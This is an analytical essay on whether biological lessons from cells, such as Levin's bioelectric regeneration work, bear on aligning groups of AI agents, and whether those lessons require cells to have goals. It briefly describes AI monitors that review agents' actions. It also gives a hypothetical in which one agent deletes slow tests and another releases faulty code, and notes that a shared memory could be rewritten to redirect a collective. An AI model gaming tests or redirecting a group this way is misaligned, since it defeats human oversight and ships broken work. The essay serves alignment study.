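# Which lessons from cells and bodies for aligning groups of AI agents depend on cells having goals

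## Cells, bodies and groups of AI agents

Every animal body begins as a single cell. In a human, that cell and its descendants divide into trillions of cells that build organs, close wounds and mostly do not grow at one another's expense. Several researchers and one company now use this as a model for getting large numbers of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little instruction along the way) to serve their group and the people the group works for. In many of the lessons they draw, they describe cells as having goals, memories or preferences. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether cells literally have these, so it matters which lessons depend on it.

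### From one cell to a body

A fertilised egg divides repeatedly into a small ball of cells with almost identical DNA. The cells come to differ in which genes are active, and that depends heavily on signals from their surroundings, such as molecules that diffuse through the tissue, contact with neighbouring cells, and forces as the tissue folds. A cell in one position becomes muscle and a cell in another becomes nerve. Some die on schedule, as the cells between the fingers of a human embryo do. The process also tolerates large disruptions. When an early mammalian embryo splits in half, each half makes up what is missing, producing identical twins.

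In *Bioelectric networks* (2023), Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, argues that electrical signals do much of this coordinating, throughout the body as well as in nerves. Channels and pumps in a cell's membrane move ions (charged atoms such as potassium, sodium and chloride) in and out. This creates an electrical difference between the inside and outside of the cell, called the membrane voltage, which is usually some tens of millivolts. When this voltage shifts, the cell may start or stop dividing, change type, or switch genes on and off.

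Most cells also have gap junctions, channels that join neighbouring cells and let ions and small molecules pass directly between their interiors. When one cell's voltage changes, current flows through the junction and shifts its neighbour's voltage. Many ion channels, and gap junctions themselves, open or close according to voltage, so the neighbour's channels respond, its current changes, and part of the change flows back. This feedback lets a sheet of cells hold a pattern of high and low voltages after the event that set it up has passed. The signals take milliseconds in nerves and hours in other tissues.

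A molecule that has crossed a gap junction carries no mark of which cell it came from. A rise in calcium has the same effect on a cell whether it began in that cell or in a neighboring one. Levin describes this as a partial erasure of the cells' individual identity. The chemistry alone supports only the weaker claim that a cell responds the same way to its own signals and its neighbor's.

There is evidence that the voltages help steer development and are not just a by-product. Before a frog embryo has a face, voltage-sensitive dyes reveal a pattern on it that marks where the eyes and mouth will form. Levin and his co-workers then reproduced the eye's pattern in other parts of the embryo by injecting RNA for particular ion channels, and whole eyes grew there.

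Textbooks cover chemical signals and gene activity more than voltage, and many of the voltage experiments come from Levin's own laboratory. He also has an interest in applying the lessons to machines. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, declare that his lab has a sponsored research agreement with Astonishing Labs, a company that wants to work on AI inspired by biology. These are reasons to separate the observations from the vocabulary he uses to report them, but they don't make the experiments wrong.

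### The axolotl's limb

Levin and his co-authors use the axolotl, a Mexican salamander, as one example of regeneration. An axolotl whose forelimb is amputated at the wrist grows back a hand, and one that loses the limb at the shoulder grows back all of it. Skin closes over the stump, cells beneath it multiply into a bud, and the bud lengthens and forms bone, muscle and digits. Growth stops when the limb reaches its proper size and shape.

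For a salamander's limb to stop regrowing at the right point wherever it was cut, the process has to respond in some way to how much of the limb is still missing. Levin points out that no single cell knows what a finger is or how many fingers a salamander should have, and concludes that the tissue as a whole has a target anatomy and works to get closer to it. Developmental biologists have long had a more modest candidate explanation. If cells keep a chemical trace of their position along the limb, and grow wherever two neighbours come from positions that should not be adjacent, then growth fills the gap and ends when no mismatch is left. This explanation doesn't require anything in the tissue to represent the whole limb.

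*From Cancer to AI Alignment* (Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, cites a 1956 experiment in which a surgeon grafted an amphibian's tail onto its flank. The tail slowly remodelled into a limb. Even the cells at its tip turned into fingers, although the tip was uninjured, so an ordinary wound response cannot be the whole explanation. By contrast, an axolotl's limb eventually stops regrowing after repeated amputations. Levin describes the tissue as habituating to the loss, the word psychologists use for an animal that learns to ignore a repeated stimulus. Scarring, or a shrinking supply of cells able to regrow, would look much the same from outside.

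### Setpoints, attractors and cognitive light cones

Three terms recur throughout this literature, and they commit a writer to different things.

A setpoint is a target value that a control system compares with its present state and adjusts to reach. If a household thermostat is set to 20 degrees and its sensor reads 17, the heating runs until the sensor reads 20. Anyone can change the target by turning the dial, without altering the boiler or the wiring, and the same machinery then works towards the new value.

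An attractor is a state that a system returns to after small disturbances. A marble in a bowl has one at the bottom, and it rolls back there when nudged. No part of the bowl stores "the bottom" as a target or measures how far away the marble is. To move the resting place, someone has to reshape the bowl. A system can have several attractors. In an egg box, for example, a hard enough push will send a marble from one hollow into another.

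The axolotl's limb fits either description, at least for an observer who only watches it grow back.

Levin coined the third term, cognitive light cone, for the size, in space and time, of the largest goal that a system can pursue. The name comes from physics, where a light cone marks out everything that an event could affect. In Pezzulo and Levin's example, a bacterium tracks the concentration of sugar immediately around it, while a person can buy sugar for a cake and can also work to stabilise world food prices over the coming century, a goal that extends beyond that person's own life. The cone need not be equally large in every direction. For example, a honey bee may navigate over long distances while its goals reach only a short way into the future. The cone also does not measure how far a system can sense or act. Lyons and colleagues note that a person can see and feel a tumour without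 being able to do anything about it.

On this scale a single cell has a tiny cone, microns across and minutes long, while a group of connected cells rebuilding a limb has one the size of the limb. Almost everything here depends on the meaning of "goal", which these authors define in a weak sense. Pezzulo and Levin mean a preferred state towards which a system moves, with no awareness required. Lyons and colleagues accept the thermostat as a minimal agent. If a thermostat qualifies, few biologists will object to saying that cells have goals, because this only means that cells regulate things. But Lyons and colleagues also credit cells, in the same paper, with learning and with flexible, context-sensitive decisions, which a thermostat lacks. Accepting that cells have goals in the weak sense does not commit a reader to this stronger one. Measuring the cone cannot settle whether cells have goals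 in the stronger sense, since anyone who measures the size of a system's goal has already assumed that it has one.

### What an AI collective is

An AI collective is many AI agents that exchange messages or share memory while working on related tasks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a small one. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a demonstration in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an AI safety research problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments, posted their findings to a common forum and built on one another's results. In 800 hours of combined agent time, with about $18,000 of computing, they closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured. Two human researchers, working far fewer hours, closed 23% in a week. These figures are Anthropic's own.

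Far larger numbers of agents already run side by side. Raj reported in the news article *AI is now building AI* (September 2026) that in August Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any given time on its most-used internal platform. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (mid-October 2026) that by August the hours of interactive AI agents outnumbered those of employees by six to one. Neither figure measures how many agents talk to each other, so 30,000 is the size of a population from which collectives can form, rather than the size of one group.

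People cannot read everything that so many agents do. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all their own agents' output. Anthropic relies on automated checks instead. Raj reports that a monitor examines every action on the platform before it takes effect, and that in August it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which reach a person.

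Aligning a single model is mostly a matter of whether it does what its developers and users want, including when nobody is looking. Testers can give it tasks and examine the output. In a collective, one agent's output is another agent's input, so trouble can arise between agents that each pass the test. Suppose one agent has the job of making a company's software tests run faster, and another releases any program that passes its tests. The first deletes a few slow tests. The second finds that everything passes and releases a faulty program. Each followed a reasonable reading of its instructions, and a monitor that looks at one action at a time might have allowed both. Anthropic evidently has cases like this in mind, since Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's monitoring aims to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents as well as immediate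 threats.

Copies of one model tend to share blind spots, so a second copy is a poor check on the first.

Alignment in a collective also has two parts. The agents must work well with one another, and the group must serve the people it is supposed to serve. A price-fixing cartel can achieve the first without the second. Bodies offer less help with the second part, since a salamander's cells do not work on behalf of anyone outside the salamander. A biological lesson about holding a group together therefore needs an extra step before it applies to keeping the group useful to people.

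### Three families of claims

The broadest claim is that shared targets bind parts into wholes. Levin argues that in cells, gap junctions and voltage join many small regulators into a network that corrects towards a target the size of an organ or a body. Pezzulo and Levin turn this into design principles for machines. Lyons and colleagues apply it to economies as well. They think prices do for people roughly what electrical signals do for cells, and suggest that markets could help to align AI with humans. Softmax, a company that trains groups of simulated agents in simple game worlds, applies the claim to people and AI. Its mission statement, *Align to flourish*, says that liver cells and muscle cells do different things from day to day but share the deeper goal of the organism's flourishing, and that people and AI agents could come to share a goal by a similar process. The company contrasts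 this with control from above, which it expects to work worse as the controlled agents become more capable.

A second group of claims concerns cancer, understood as defection from the body. Lyons and colleagues argue that cancer-causing genes or prolonged stress cut cells off from the electrical network of the tissue. The cells then fall back on dividing, migrating and feeding, and treat the rest of the body as mere surroundings. Lyons and colleagues write that such cells are no more selfish than healthy ones but "just have smaller selves". They treat misalignment between humans and AI as the same kind of failure, in which cognitive light cones do not extend far enough to include the other parties, and they credit earlier papers by Bennett with linking this theory of cancer to AI alignment. Evolutionary biologists often describe cancer instead as cheating, in which a cell line breaks a rule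 that the others keep and outbreeds them. The first account suggests restoring the connection as a remedy, while the second suggests policing.

The claim that a collective's target can be rewritten rests largely on flatworms that regrow a head after amputation. Levin reports that briefly altering the voltage pattern in a fragment of the worm makes it grow two heads, one at each end, and that later fragments of that worm also grow two heads with no further treatment and no change to the genes. He concludes that the tissue holds its target in an electrical state that an outsider can edit. If an AI collective similarly kept its target in shared memory, anyone able to write to that memory could redirect the whole group without retraining any of its members. This could be used to correct the group or to attack it. The worm is also open to both experimenters and other organisms, since Levin notes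 that certain bacteria can produce the two-headed form.

Suppose that cells are only coupled chemical systems, whose voltages and concentrations settle into attractors, and that nothing inside them represents or prefers an outcome. The limb would still stop growing and the worm would still have two heads, but the arguments from these observations to AI would be less secure, because several depend on cells having goals. If liver cells and muscle cells have no goal in common, they are not an example of individuals taking on a shared one, and Softmax would need some other reason to expect AI agents to do so. The claim about rewriting may need much less, perhaps only a stable state that the whole group responds to and that someone can change.

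## What it would mean for a cell to have a goal, and how to test whether a lesson needs it

Watching a system reach an end state does not show whether it had a goal. A heated room and a ball sinking through syrup can follow the same equation, but only the room has anything like a target.

### A warming room and a sinking ball

Suppose a room is at 15 degrees and someone has set its thermostat to 20. The heater runs harder the further the room is below 20, so that the gap closes at a rate of 10% a minute. (Ignore, for now, the heat that escapes through the walls.) If T is the temperature and t the time in minutes, then

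dT/dt = 0.1 × (20 − T)

The left side is how fast the temperature rises, and the right side is a tenth of the remaining gap. The solution is T = 20 − 5e^(−0.1t). After ten minutes about 37% of the original five-degree gap is left, which is 1.8 degrees, so the room is at about 18.2 degrees.

A small ball is released in a bowl of very thick syrup, 5 centimetres to one side of the lowest point. Near the bottom of a smooth bowl, the pull towards the lowest point is proportional to the distance from it. The syrup stops the ball from building up momentum, so its speed depends only on the pull. With syrup of the right thickness, the distance also shrinks at 10% a minute, and after ten minutes the ball is 1.8 centimetres from the bottom. Someone with only the two columns of measurements could not tell which came from the thermostat.

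The dynamical reading of a system describes its states, how its parts affect one another, and where it settles. It fits both the room and the ball. The control-system reading adds that part of the system stores a setpoint, and that the gap between the setpoint and the present state drives the correction. This fits the room but not the ball. The literal reading, applied to a cell, adds that the cell itself represents an outcome, learns, and chooses among ways of reaching it. A person who feels cold and decides what to do about it meets this description, but an ordinary thermostat doesn't.

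A system that fits a stronger reading also fits the weaker ones. A room with a thermostat also has an attractor at 20 degrees, and a person who decides to put on a coat also has a body that regulates its own temperature. So biologists who argue about a cell rarely dispute that the dynamical reading is true of it, but they disagree about whether that reading is enough.

### Change the target, block the route, repeat the experience

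Turning the thermostat's dial to 22 sends the room to 22 at the same 10% rate. Sliding the whole bowl two centimetres to the left likewise moves the ball's resting place without changing the strength of the pull, and each change alters only one number in the system's equation. Unlike the bowl, the thermostat has a separate part that stores its target. If someone unplugs the heater, the dial still reads 22 and the thermostat still registers that the room is too cold. If gravity disappeared, nothing in the bowl would mark where the ball should go. An experimenter who claims that a tissue stores a target therefore needs to find the part that holds it, change only that part, and see the same cellular machinery build towards the new outcome. A changed outcome alone is weaker evidence, since a hard push also sends a marble into another hollow of an egg box.

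The second intervention is to block the usual route. The psychologist William James contrasted iron filings, which stay pressed against a card that separates them from a magnet, with Romeo, who finds a way over the wall between him and Juliet. A thermostat with a broken heater keeps signalling for heat, like the filings, whereas a cold person shuts the window or goes to a neighbour's house. A detour is especially good evidence of a goal when it begins by making things worse. A ball in syrup can't take such a detour, because it only moves downhill. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (Watson, 2023) makes this the core of a minimal notion of goal-directedness, in which a system gives up short-term gains for larger later ones and draws on knowledge acquired through experience.

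The dung beetle in *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) leaves a crowded pile of dung from whichever side it starts, and it ends up well away even when an obstacle forces it to turn back towards the pile for a while. The chapter calls these two abilities plasticity and persistence. The ball has weak versions of both, because it reaches the bottom from any side and returns after a nudge, but it makes no detour like the beetle's turn back towards the pile.

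A backup route may also be built in. A heating system with two boilers and a switch will change boilers when one fails, which takes no ingenuity. The best test is an obstacle that neither the system nor its ancestors have met, but it is hard to show that an obstacle is new to cells, because their ancestors met so many.

The third intervention repeats an experience. Suppose someone opens the window at six every evening. A plain thermostat reacts on the thirtieth evening as it did on the first, while one that logs temperatures can start heating at ten to six. Repetition changes the ball's behaviour too, because the syrup dries out and each trip takes longer. So a change that comes with repetition is only learning if it depends on what the experience was, and researchers need controls to show that. When an animal stops responding to a sound, psychologists play a different one, and if the full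 response comes back, tiredness can't be the explanation. The axolotl limb that stops regrowing after repeated amputations, which Levin describes as habituation, would need a similar check.

A learning thermostat passes this third test but cannot compensate for a broken heater. Memory, learning and flexible choice therefore don't always occur together, and a cell might have one without the others.

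### Goals as whatever goal-based tools can handle

*Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026) sets a very low bar for having a goal. On its account, a system has a goal whenever we can predict and control it well with tools from fields that deal in goals, such as control theory and behavioural science. An agent is a system that can promote its goals. It need not be conscious or even alive, so viruses, computer programs and corporations can qualify. An agent needs at least persistence and plasticity, and plasticity here includes being open to a change of goal. A thermostat counts as an agent because it has both, while granite has neither.

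Above that minimum, Levin and Resnik list 24 further characteristics, including learning, using new means, planning and morality. An agent's intelligence corresponds roughly to how many of them it has. They attribute some of the higher ones even to cells. For example, they credit flatworm tissue with a mental representation because it stores an electrical pattern of what to build after an injury. They give no necessary and sufficient conditions for goal-directedness because they regard it as a family of overlapping features that no rigid definition would capture.

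The idea that we can say a thing has goals when it is useful to do so owes much to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote an essay with Levin in 2020. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Taking the physical stance means working from its make-up and the laws of physics. Taking the design stance means working from what it is for, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven because someone set it for seven. Taking the intentional stance means assuming that it has beliefs and goals and asking what it would be sensible for it to do. People predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it is trying to win and looking for a good move, not by working from the voltages in its chips.

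Levin and Resnik's main evidence is that an experimenter can sometimes get a large, organised result with little intervention. In frogs, a treatment during the first 24 hours after an amputation can set off a year and a half of leg regrowth, without anyone directing individual cells. Levin and Resnik argue that this is a sign that the experimenter is addressing the tissue at the right level, as something that solves problems. The result is good evidence that the tissue supplies most of the organisation, but it doesn't show which reading is true, because the dynamical reading also predicts that small triggers will have large, orderly effects in a system with several attractors.

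They respond to the objection that cells merely follow chemistry by pointing out that human brains do too. They add that insisting on the lowest level of explanation would be like explaining software with Maxwell's equations, the laws of electromagnetism. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks that chemistry rules out goals. They respond to the charge of mistaking complexity for intelligence by arguing that only experiments that disturb a system can reveal its abilities. They also defend the idea of cognition without a brain, on the grounds that the brain's components, including ion channels and electrical synapses, are far older than brains and already carry signals in mats of bacteria. But shared components are weak evidence of shared abilities, since doorbells and computers both use copper wire.

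Levin and Resnik also say that biologists should not abandon existing approaches, and they allow that it may be possible to explain homeostasis (the way a body holds its temperature or blood sugar steady) without mentioning agency. This seems inconsistent with their other replies, since they call a thermostat, the textbook model of homeostasis, an agent.

Their definition also makes it difficult to draw lessons from cells. If a goal exists whenever goal-based tools work well on a system, then the goal can't be the reason the tools work well. Levin and Resnik themselves describe the detection of agency as dependent on the observer. On this definition, "cells cooperate because they share a goal" means something closer to "an observer can predict cells well by treating them as if they shared a goal", which gives an engineer much less to copy.

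### Beliefs and goals in a pointer

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) try to make Dennett's idea exact in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. They ask when someone can consistently interpret the states of a physical system as beliefs. Their basic requirement is that the states change as the beliefs would under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

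Suppose a pointer on a scale moves one notch to the right for each red bead that drops into a tray and one notch to the left for each blue bead. The beads all come from one of two jars, one two-thirds red and the other two-thirds blue. The mostly red jar is twice as likely to yield a red bead, so each red bead should double the odds in favour of that jar and each blue bead should halve them. If the zero mark stands for even odds and each notch to the right for a doubling, the pointer's movements match Bayes' rule exactly. At three notches to the right, the odds are eight to one, so the pointer can be said to "believe" with 89% confidence that the beads come from the mostly red jar.

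The same pointer fits other interpretations. If the jars are three-quarters red and three-quarters blue, each notch triples the odds, and the third notch means 96% confidence. Nothing inside the pointer determines which belief it has. The rule also allows trivial interpretations. Beads are no evidence about tomorrow's weather, so a belief about the weather should stay the same however many fall. One can therefore interpret the pointer, or a stone, as holding a fixed belief about the weather without breaking Bayes' rule.

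*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, Virgo and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to goals, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) develops the mathematics. In this scheme, roughly, a system behaves as if it had a goal when its behaviour is the best available for some combination of beliefs and measure of success. This condition is easy to meet, because any behaviour is the best available if the measure rates every outcome equally. One can also write a measure that only the ball in syrup satisfies, such as "move exactly as a ball in syrup moves". A goal description is informative about a system only when the describer fixes it in advance, keeps it short, and finds that it predicts what the system does in new conditions.

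Control engineering offers a less trivial route from targets to beliefs. If a draught cools the heated room by 0.2 degrees a minute, the simple heater holds it only at 18, where heating by a tenth of the two-degree gap each minute offsets the draught. The usual remedy is a component that keeps a running total of past shortfalls and adds heat in proportion to it. Once the room settles at 20, the stored total corresponds to the strength of the draught. Control theorists generalised this in the 1970s as the internal model principle, which says that, under certain assumptions, a controller that fully cancels a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever produces them. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects such models to the kind of belief that Virgo and colleagues define. So even a thermostat that uses one stored number to compensate for a draught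 can count as having beliefs about its surroundings.

Under definitions as undemanding as these, saying that cells literally have goals commits us to almost nothing. The remaining dispute is about whether cells use memories, learn from experience and solve problems that are new to them. "Goal" is a poor word for that dispute because both sides can accept it and mean different things.

### Self-maintenance and the parts of a body

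Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, use a different criterion. They ask what would happen if someone isolated a biological entity and put it down at random in its normal environment. If it could keep itself going for a time and reproduce, it is a candidate for having goals. If it could do so only after someone had fitted it back into a particular place in a larger system, it is a part of that system, and any goals are more likely to belong to the system.

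A human gene fails the test because nothing copies it outside the right position in the right machinery. Some jumping genes pass within a cell, since they code for the enzymes that copy them to new places in the genome. Many human cells pass, though the long nerve cells that drive muscles don't. Tissues mostly fail (a skin graft, for example, dies unless it gains a blood supply), and organs fail for similar reasons. Whole organisms pass, and so do many insect colonies, as beekeepers show when they move a hive. Bourrat and Barron concede that the result depends on which environment one picks, and that the choice is partly arbitrary.

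Passing the test only makes something a candidate. Bourrat and Barron deliberately leave open whether a cell really represents a goal, and they reject any purpose that physics and chemistry couldn't explain even in principle. They then ask a separate question, which is whether it helps to mention goals in explaining the thing. Crossing the two questions gives four combinations:

| | Explanation without goals | Explanation that uses goals |
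|---|---|---|
| **Can maintain itself** | How a bacterium regulates its genes, step by step | A cheetah hunts in order to get food |
| **Cannot maintain itself** | The steps of a standard biochemical pathway | A gene has the goal of making copies of itself |

The difficult cases are in the bottom right corner, where goal language is useful but the thing described may not have goals. "The heart is for pumping blood" is useful shorthand that doesn't require believing a heart has aims. Thinking of genes as competitors, known as the gene's-eye view, has produced many good hypotheses in evolutionary biology. Levin and Resnik infer from such successes that goal language is legitimate wherever it leads to discoveries. Bourrat and Barron conclude only that the language is useful, and treat whether the thing could have goals as a separate question. Their account seems better, because otherwise the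 success of the gene's-eye view would oblige biologists to treat genes as agents.

Shorthand can also mislead. Biologists once believed that a worker bee's role was to serve the queen and raise her offspring, and this hid how much workers collectively control her. Anyone who used the hive as a model of loyal subordinates would have had the direction of control backwards.

Bourrat and Barron call it a form of the metonymic fallacy to credit a part with a property that only the whole has. A severed axolotl limb dies, so if the regrowing stump has a target anatomy in any stronger sense than a thermostat has a target temperature, that anatomical target is better attributed to the whole animal than to the stump. The case is less clear for flatworms, because a severed fragment can survive and regrow into a complete worm.

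### A concept without a research programme?

A sceptic would say that even this grants too much. In *Biological agency: a concept without a research program*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue that feedback mechanisms at several scales, shaped by natural selection, already explain everything the idea of agency was supposed to. They also argue that there is no evidence that adopting the idea would advance experiments.

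*A new paper attacking the idea of "purpose, agency, and goals"* (2025), a post on the biology blog Why Evolution Is True, reproduces the central argument of the paper it discusses. The example is a stem cell, whose goal might be to differentiate, that is, to become a specialised cell such as a nerve or muscle cell. If it dies instead, was that its goal? Unless researchers can tie a goal to some detectable feature of the cell other than what the cell ends up doing, they can only infer the goal from the result, and then the goal explains nothing. In wound healing, for example, saying that the tissue pursues the goal of closing the wound doesn't predict when healing will go wrong, as it does when a tumour forms. An account of the signals that start and stop cell division at least indicates where to look for the cause.

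The demand is reasonable, and the control-system reading can sometimes meet it. A thermostat's dial is a detectable feature, and an engineer can read the target temperature from it while the room is still cold or after the heater has broken. For a tissue, the equivalent would be a state that experimenters can measure before the outcome, that predicts the outcome, and that changes the outcome when altered. DiFrisco and Gawne doubt that anyone can identify such a state in organisms without appealing to natural selection. Whether anyone can is a question for experiments, and Levin's flatworm experiments are the best-known attempt to answer it.

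In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error. He argues that agency is a phenomenon with mechanisms, like photosynthesis or the melting of ice, and isn't meant to compete with mechanisms as an explanation. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but it doesn't predict which way a particular hare will turn or whether a tired fox will give chase. He also points out that biologists routinely talk about error correction when a cell copies its DNA, and that there can be no errors without a standard. He partly concedes the point about the stem cell. He calls the demand for a criterion a good one, and accepts that it goes beyond the evidence to say all organisms choose on the basis of desires.

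If Ball is right that agency is a label for something that mechanisms produce, then calling cells agents adds little by itself to a lesson for AI. An engineer who wants to reproduce the same phenomenon in a group of AI agents still has to know which mechanism produces it in cells and whether the AI agents could have a similar one.

Two further comments in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) narrow the disagreement. Sonia Sultan, a biologist at Wesleyan University whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, says that by agency she doesn't mean conscious desire, intention or anything "spooky". Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology at the University of Bristol, thinks agency in that sense is often a fancy synonym for plasticity, the well-known ability of organisms to respond differently in different conditions. He wants to keep real agents separate from things that only act as if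 they were agents.

### The substitution test

These positions may never converge, but someone who wants to learn from cells can still apply the substitution test to one lesson at a time. They restate the lesson without "goal", "want", "prefer" or "decide", then check whether the biology is still true and whether the step from the biology to AI still follows.

For example, skin cells stop dividing once a wound has closed. Someone might argue that they stop because they share the goal of closing it, and that AI agents with a shared goal will likewise stop when the job is done. Without goal words, the biological claim is that the cells stop when signals from their surroundings, including contact with neighbours on every side, switch division off. That claim is true, but it doesn't imply that a shared goal will make agents stop. The lesson still holds in a changed form, which is to give each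 agent a reliable local sign that the work is finished.

An objection follows from Levin and Resnik's point about Maxwell's equations. One can restate anything without goal words, even a human conversation, by listing what every particle does. If that counted, every lesson would pass the test.

The philosophical essay *Folk-Psychological Explanations* considers a thermostat that keeps a room near 68 degrees Fahrenheit. We can describe it without a goal by saying that the switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. Because this single physical account matches the single goal-based one, the essay concludes that we should prefer the physical account. It treats intentionality as genuine only where a goal unites cases that no single physical account does, as when a person shuts a window one day and visits a neighbour the next, both times to get warm. By this standard, the goal-free version of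 a lesson in the substitution test must be about as compact as the original and cover the same cases, including those in which someone changes the target, blocks the route or repeats the experience. A list of particle movements is not compact and does not cover all of those cases.

In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda similarly requires a scientific account of agency to show where agency sits among causes and why explanations need it. Both conditions depend on current knowledge. If we can't restate a lesson without goals today, someone may still find a mechanism that lets us do so, so the failure is evidence for cellular goals but not proof.

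Goals can enter a lesson in three places. One is the premise about biology, as in the wound example, and the relevant evidence there comes from interventions on cells.

A lesson from cells may also fail to carry over to AI because the two don't have goals in the same sense. Goals are often easier to show in AI agents. An agent's task usually sits in a written instruction that someone can edit without retraining the model, and when one command fails, the agent tends to try another. If it keeps notes, it may do better the second time. The argument "cells have goals, AI agents have goals, and therefore what works for cells will work for agents" can fail even if both premises are true, because "goal" can mean a planned outcome for an agent and a regulated voltage for a cell. Cells have the stronger claim when the test is self-maintenance, since many can keep themselves going, while a copy of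 a language model runs only where people have already supplied the servers, software and electricity.

The last place is a claim about interests, for instance that an arrangement is good for its members, or that they would have reason to accept it. Substitution doesn't work for such a claim, because "good for" has no goal-free translation. Having a stored target isn't enough to establish it either, since a thermostat has one and a room that stays at 15 degrees is not bad for the thermostat. Bourrat and Barron's criterion comes closer, because an entity that maintains itself can at least fail to. But if cells do have interests, bodies are an uncomfortable model, because some cells die for the sake of the whole, as the cells between a human embryo's fingers do when the hand forms.

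## Coupled cells that settle on a common target

Levin holds that gap junctions join cells, each with small targets, into a network with a tissue-sized target. The lesson for AI would be that linking agents through a shared signal gives them a common target that none of them holds alone. A simulation from Levin's laboratory is meant to show how cells could get from small targets to large ones.

### Evolving a tissue with three stripes

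Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues (2023), in *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis*, gave simulated cells the French flag problem, a standard puzzle about how a uniform tissue acquires distinct regions. Cells on a flat grid have to form a blue, a white and a red stripe. A cell's colour depends only on how much morphogen it contains, a signalling molecule whose concentration determines what a cell becomes. The cell is blue above 10 units, white between 5 and 10, and red below 5. Every cell starts blue, so the other two stripes appear only if the cells move morphogen through their gap junctions.

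The cells also have to stay alive. Each starts with 70 units of energy and loses 0.8 at every step of the simulation, plus 0.25 whenever it changes colour. A cell that gained no energy and never changed colour would last about 87 steps. At each step, a cell gains energy in proportion to how close its whole stripe is to the right pattern, so it can do everything right and still run out of energy because of cells at the far end of the stripe.

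A copy of the same small neural network controls each cell in a tissue. Its 11 inputs include the cell's own levels of morphogen and energy, how similar the cell is to its neighbours, and how much the size of its connected patch of same-coloured cells differs from the size of one stripe. Its outputs set how much morphogen the cell passes on, how wide it opens its gap junctions, and how much stress signal it sends, along with how much of a second signal that cancels it.

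An evolutionary algorithm, rather than a programmer, produced the rules inside the network. It started with 350 candidate tissues, let each develop for 100 steps, and scored it by the percentage of its cells that had the right colour. It then varied the better ones and repeated the process for 250 generations. The algorithm scored whole tissues, much as natural selection acts on whole embryos.

In the tissue that Pio-Lopez and colleagues studied most closely, the left side stayed blue and served as a reservoir of morphogen for the rest. By step 90 the pattern was 95.1% correct, with four blue cells in the red stripe. The average over 20 runs was 94.4%. The red stripe mostly influenced the white one before step 60, and then the influence reversed, so no region led throughout.

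Next they damaged the finished tissue. At step 110, longer than any tissue had lived during evolution, they turned two columns of the red stripe white. The tissue repaired the stripe within 10 steps, though a few blue cells appeared in the white stripe, and by step 200 it was back at 95.1%. When they turned the entire red stripe white, the tissue failed to recover and died.

Pio-Lopez and colleagues also let the tissue run for 1,000 steps. It wandered away from the flag several times without any outside disturbance, first at step 285, and came back each time, ending with 96.3% of its cells correct. They describe this as "delayed gratification", because the tissue got worse while removing its misplaced blue cells and then ended up better. Such a detour would be good evidence that the tissue has a goal in a stronger sense than a thermostat does. But the percentages imply a grid of 81 cells,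 so the rise from 95.1% to 96.3% is one more correct cell. Over 20 long runs the average was only 87.7%, lower than at the end of development. A tissue that drifts at random and usually gets pulled back would behave in much the same way.

### What the simulation had to be given

Pio-Lopez and colleagues use "goal" in the control engineer's sense, which doesn't imply self-awareness. By that definition, the flag tissue has a goal. It has a better claim to one than a ball in syrup does, because a signal about the error affects what the cells do.

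The paper tests whether evolution is enough to turn small metabolic setpoints into a tissue-sized one, but its simulation contained the tissue-sized target from the start, in the rule that distributes energy and in the score that decides which tissues survive. Each cell also receives as an input the difference between the size of its patch and the size of a proper stripe. A real cell would need some chemical way of working out that difference.

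Pio-Lopez and colleagues changed the target pattern at step 60, while the tissues were still developing, and replaced any cells that died with white ones. Ten evolved tissues reached 74% of the new pattern on average. The cells were therefore flexible, but the experiment changed the programmer's target rather than finding and editing the part of a tissue that stores its target.

The simulation does show that cells with no view of the whole can evolve to build and repair a large pattern when their survival depends on it. Pio-Lopez and colleagues point out that one can treat the set-up as multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn from rewards that depend on what the others do. This description is fair, and it makes the simulation more useful to someone training AI agents than the language of scaled-up goals does.

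### Headless worms that grow a head months later

The tissue changed suddenly long after it seemed finished, which suggested an experiment on real animals. Pio-Lopez and colleagues cut fragments from flatworms and treated them for three days with a drug that blocks a signal needed for regeneration. The researchers kept watching the fragments after they healed without heads, the point at which biologists had assumed the process ended.

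Of 181 headless worms, 22% changed shape at least four weeks after the cut, with no further treatment. Most of these changes came between weeks 4 and 10, although some worms began growing heads as late as week 18. Of the worms that changed, 61% (about 13% of all the headless worms) regained a normal body with one head. Another 18% split in two and grew a head at the wound on the rear end, and the rest developed odd outgrowths. The worms that did not change shrank because they couldn't eat without a head.

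This is a striking observation about flatworms, but it is weaker evidence for the simulation. The simulated tissue left the correct pattern and returned to it, whereas the worms started with an incorrect pattern and most of them later reached the correct one. The experiment also did not measure whether the worms' cells use anything like the simulated signals. The worms and the simulation share a long quiet period followed by abrupt change, but many systems without goals behave that way.

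### Two cells and a threshold

A much smaller model reproduces a good deal of this. Take two cells, and measure the voltage V of each on a scale where a lone cell comes to rest at either +1 or −1. The voltage of each cell changes at the rate

V′ = V − V³ + g(other − V)

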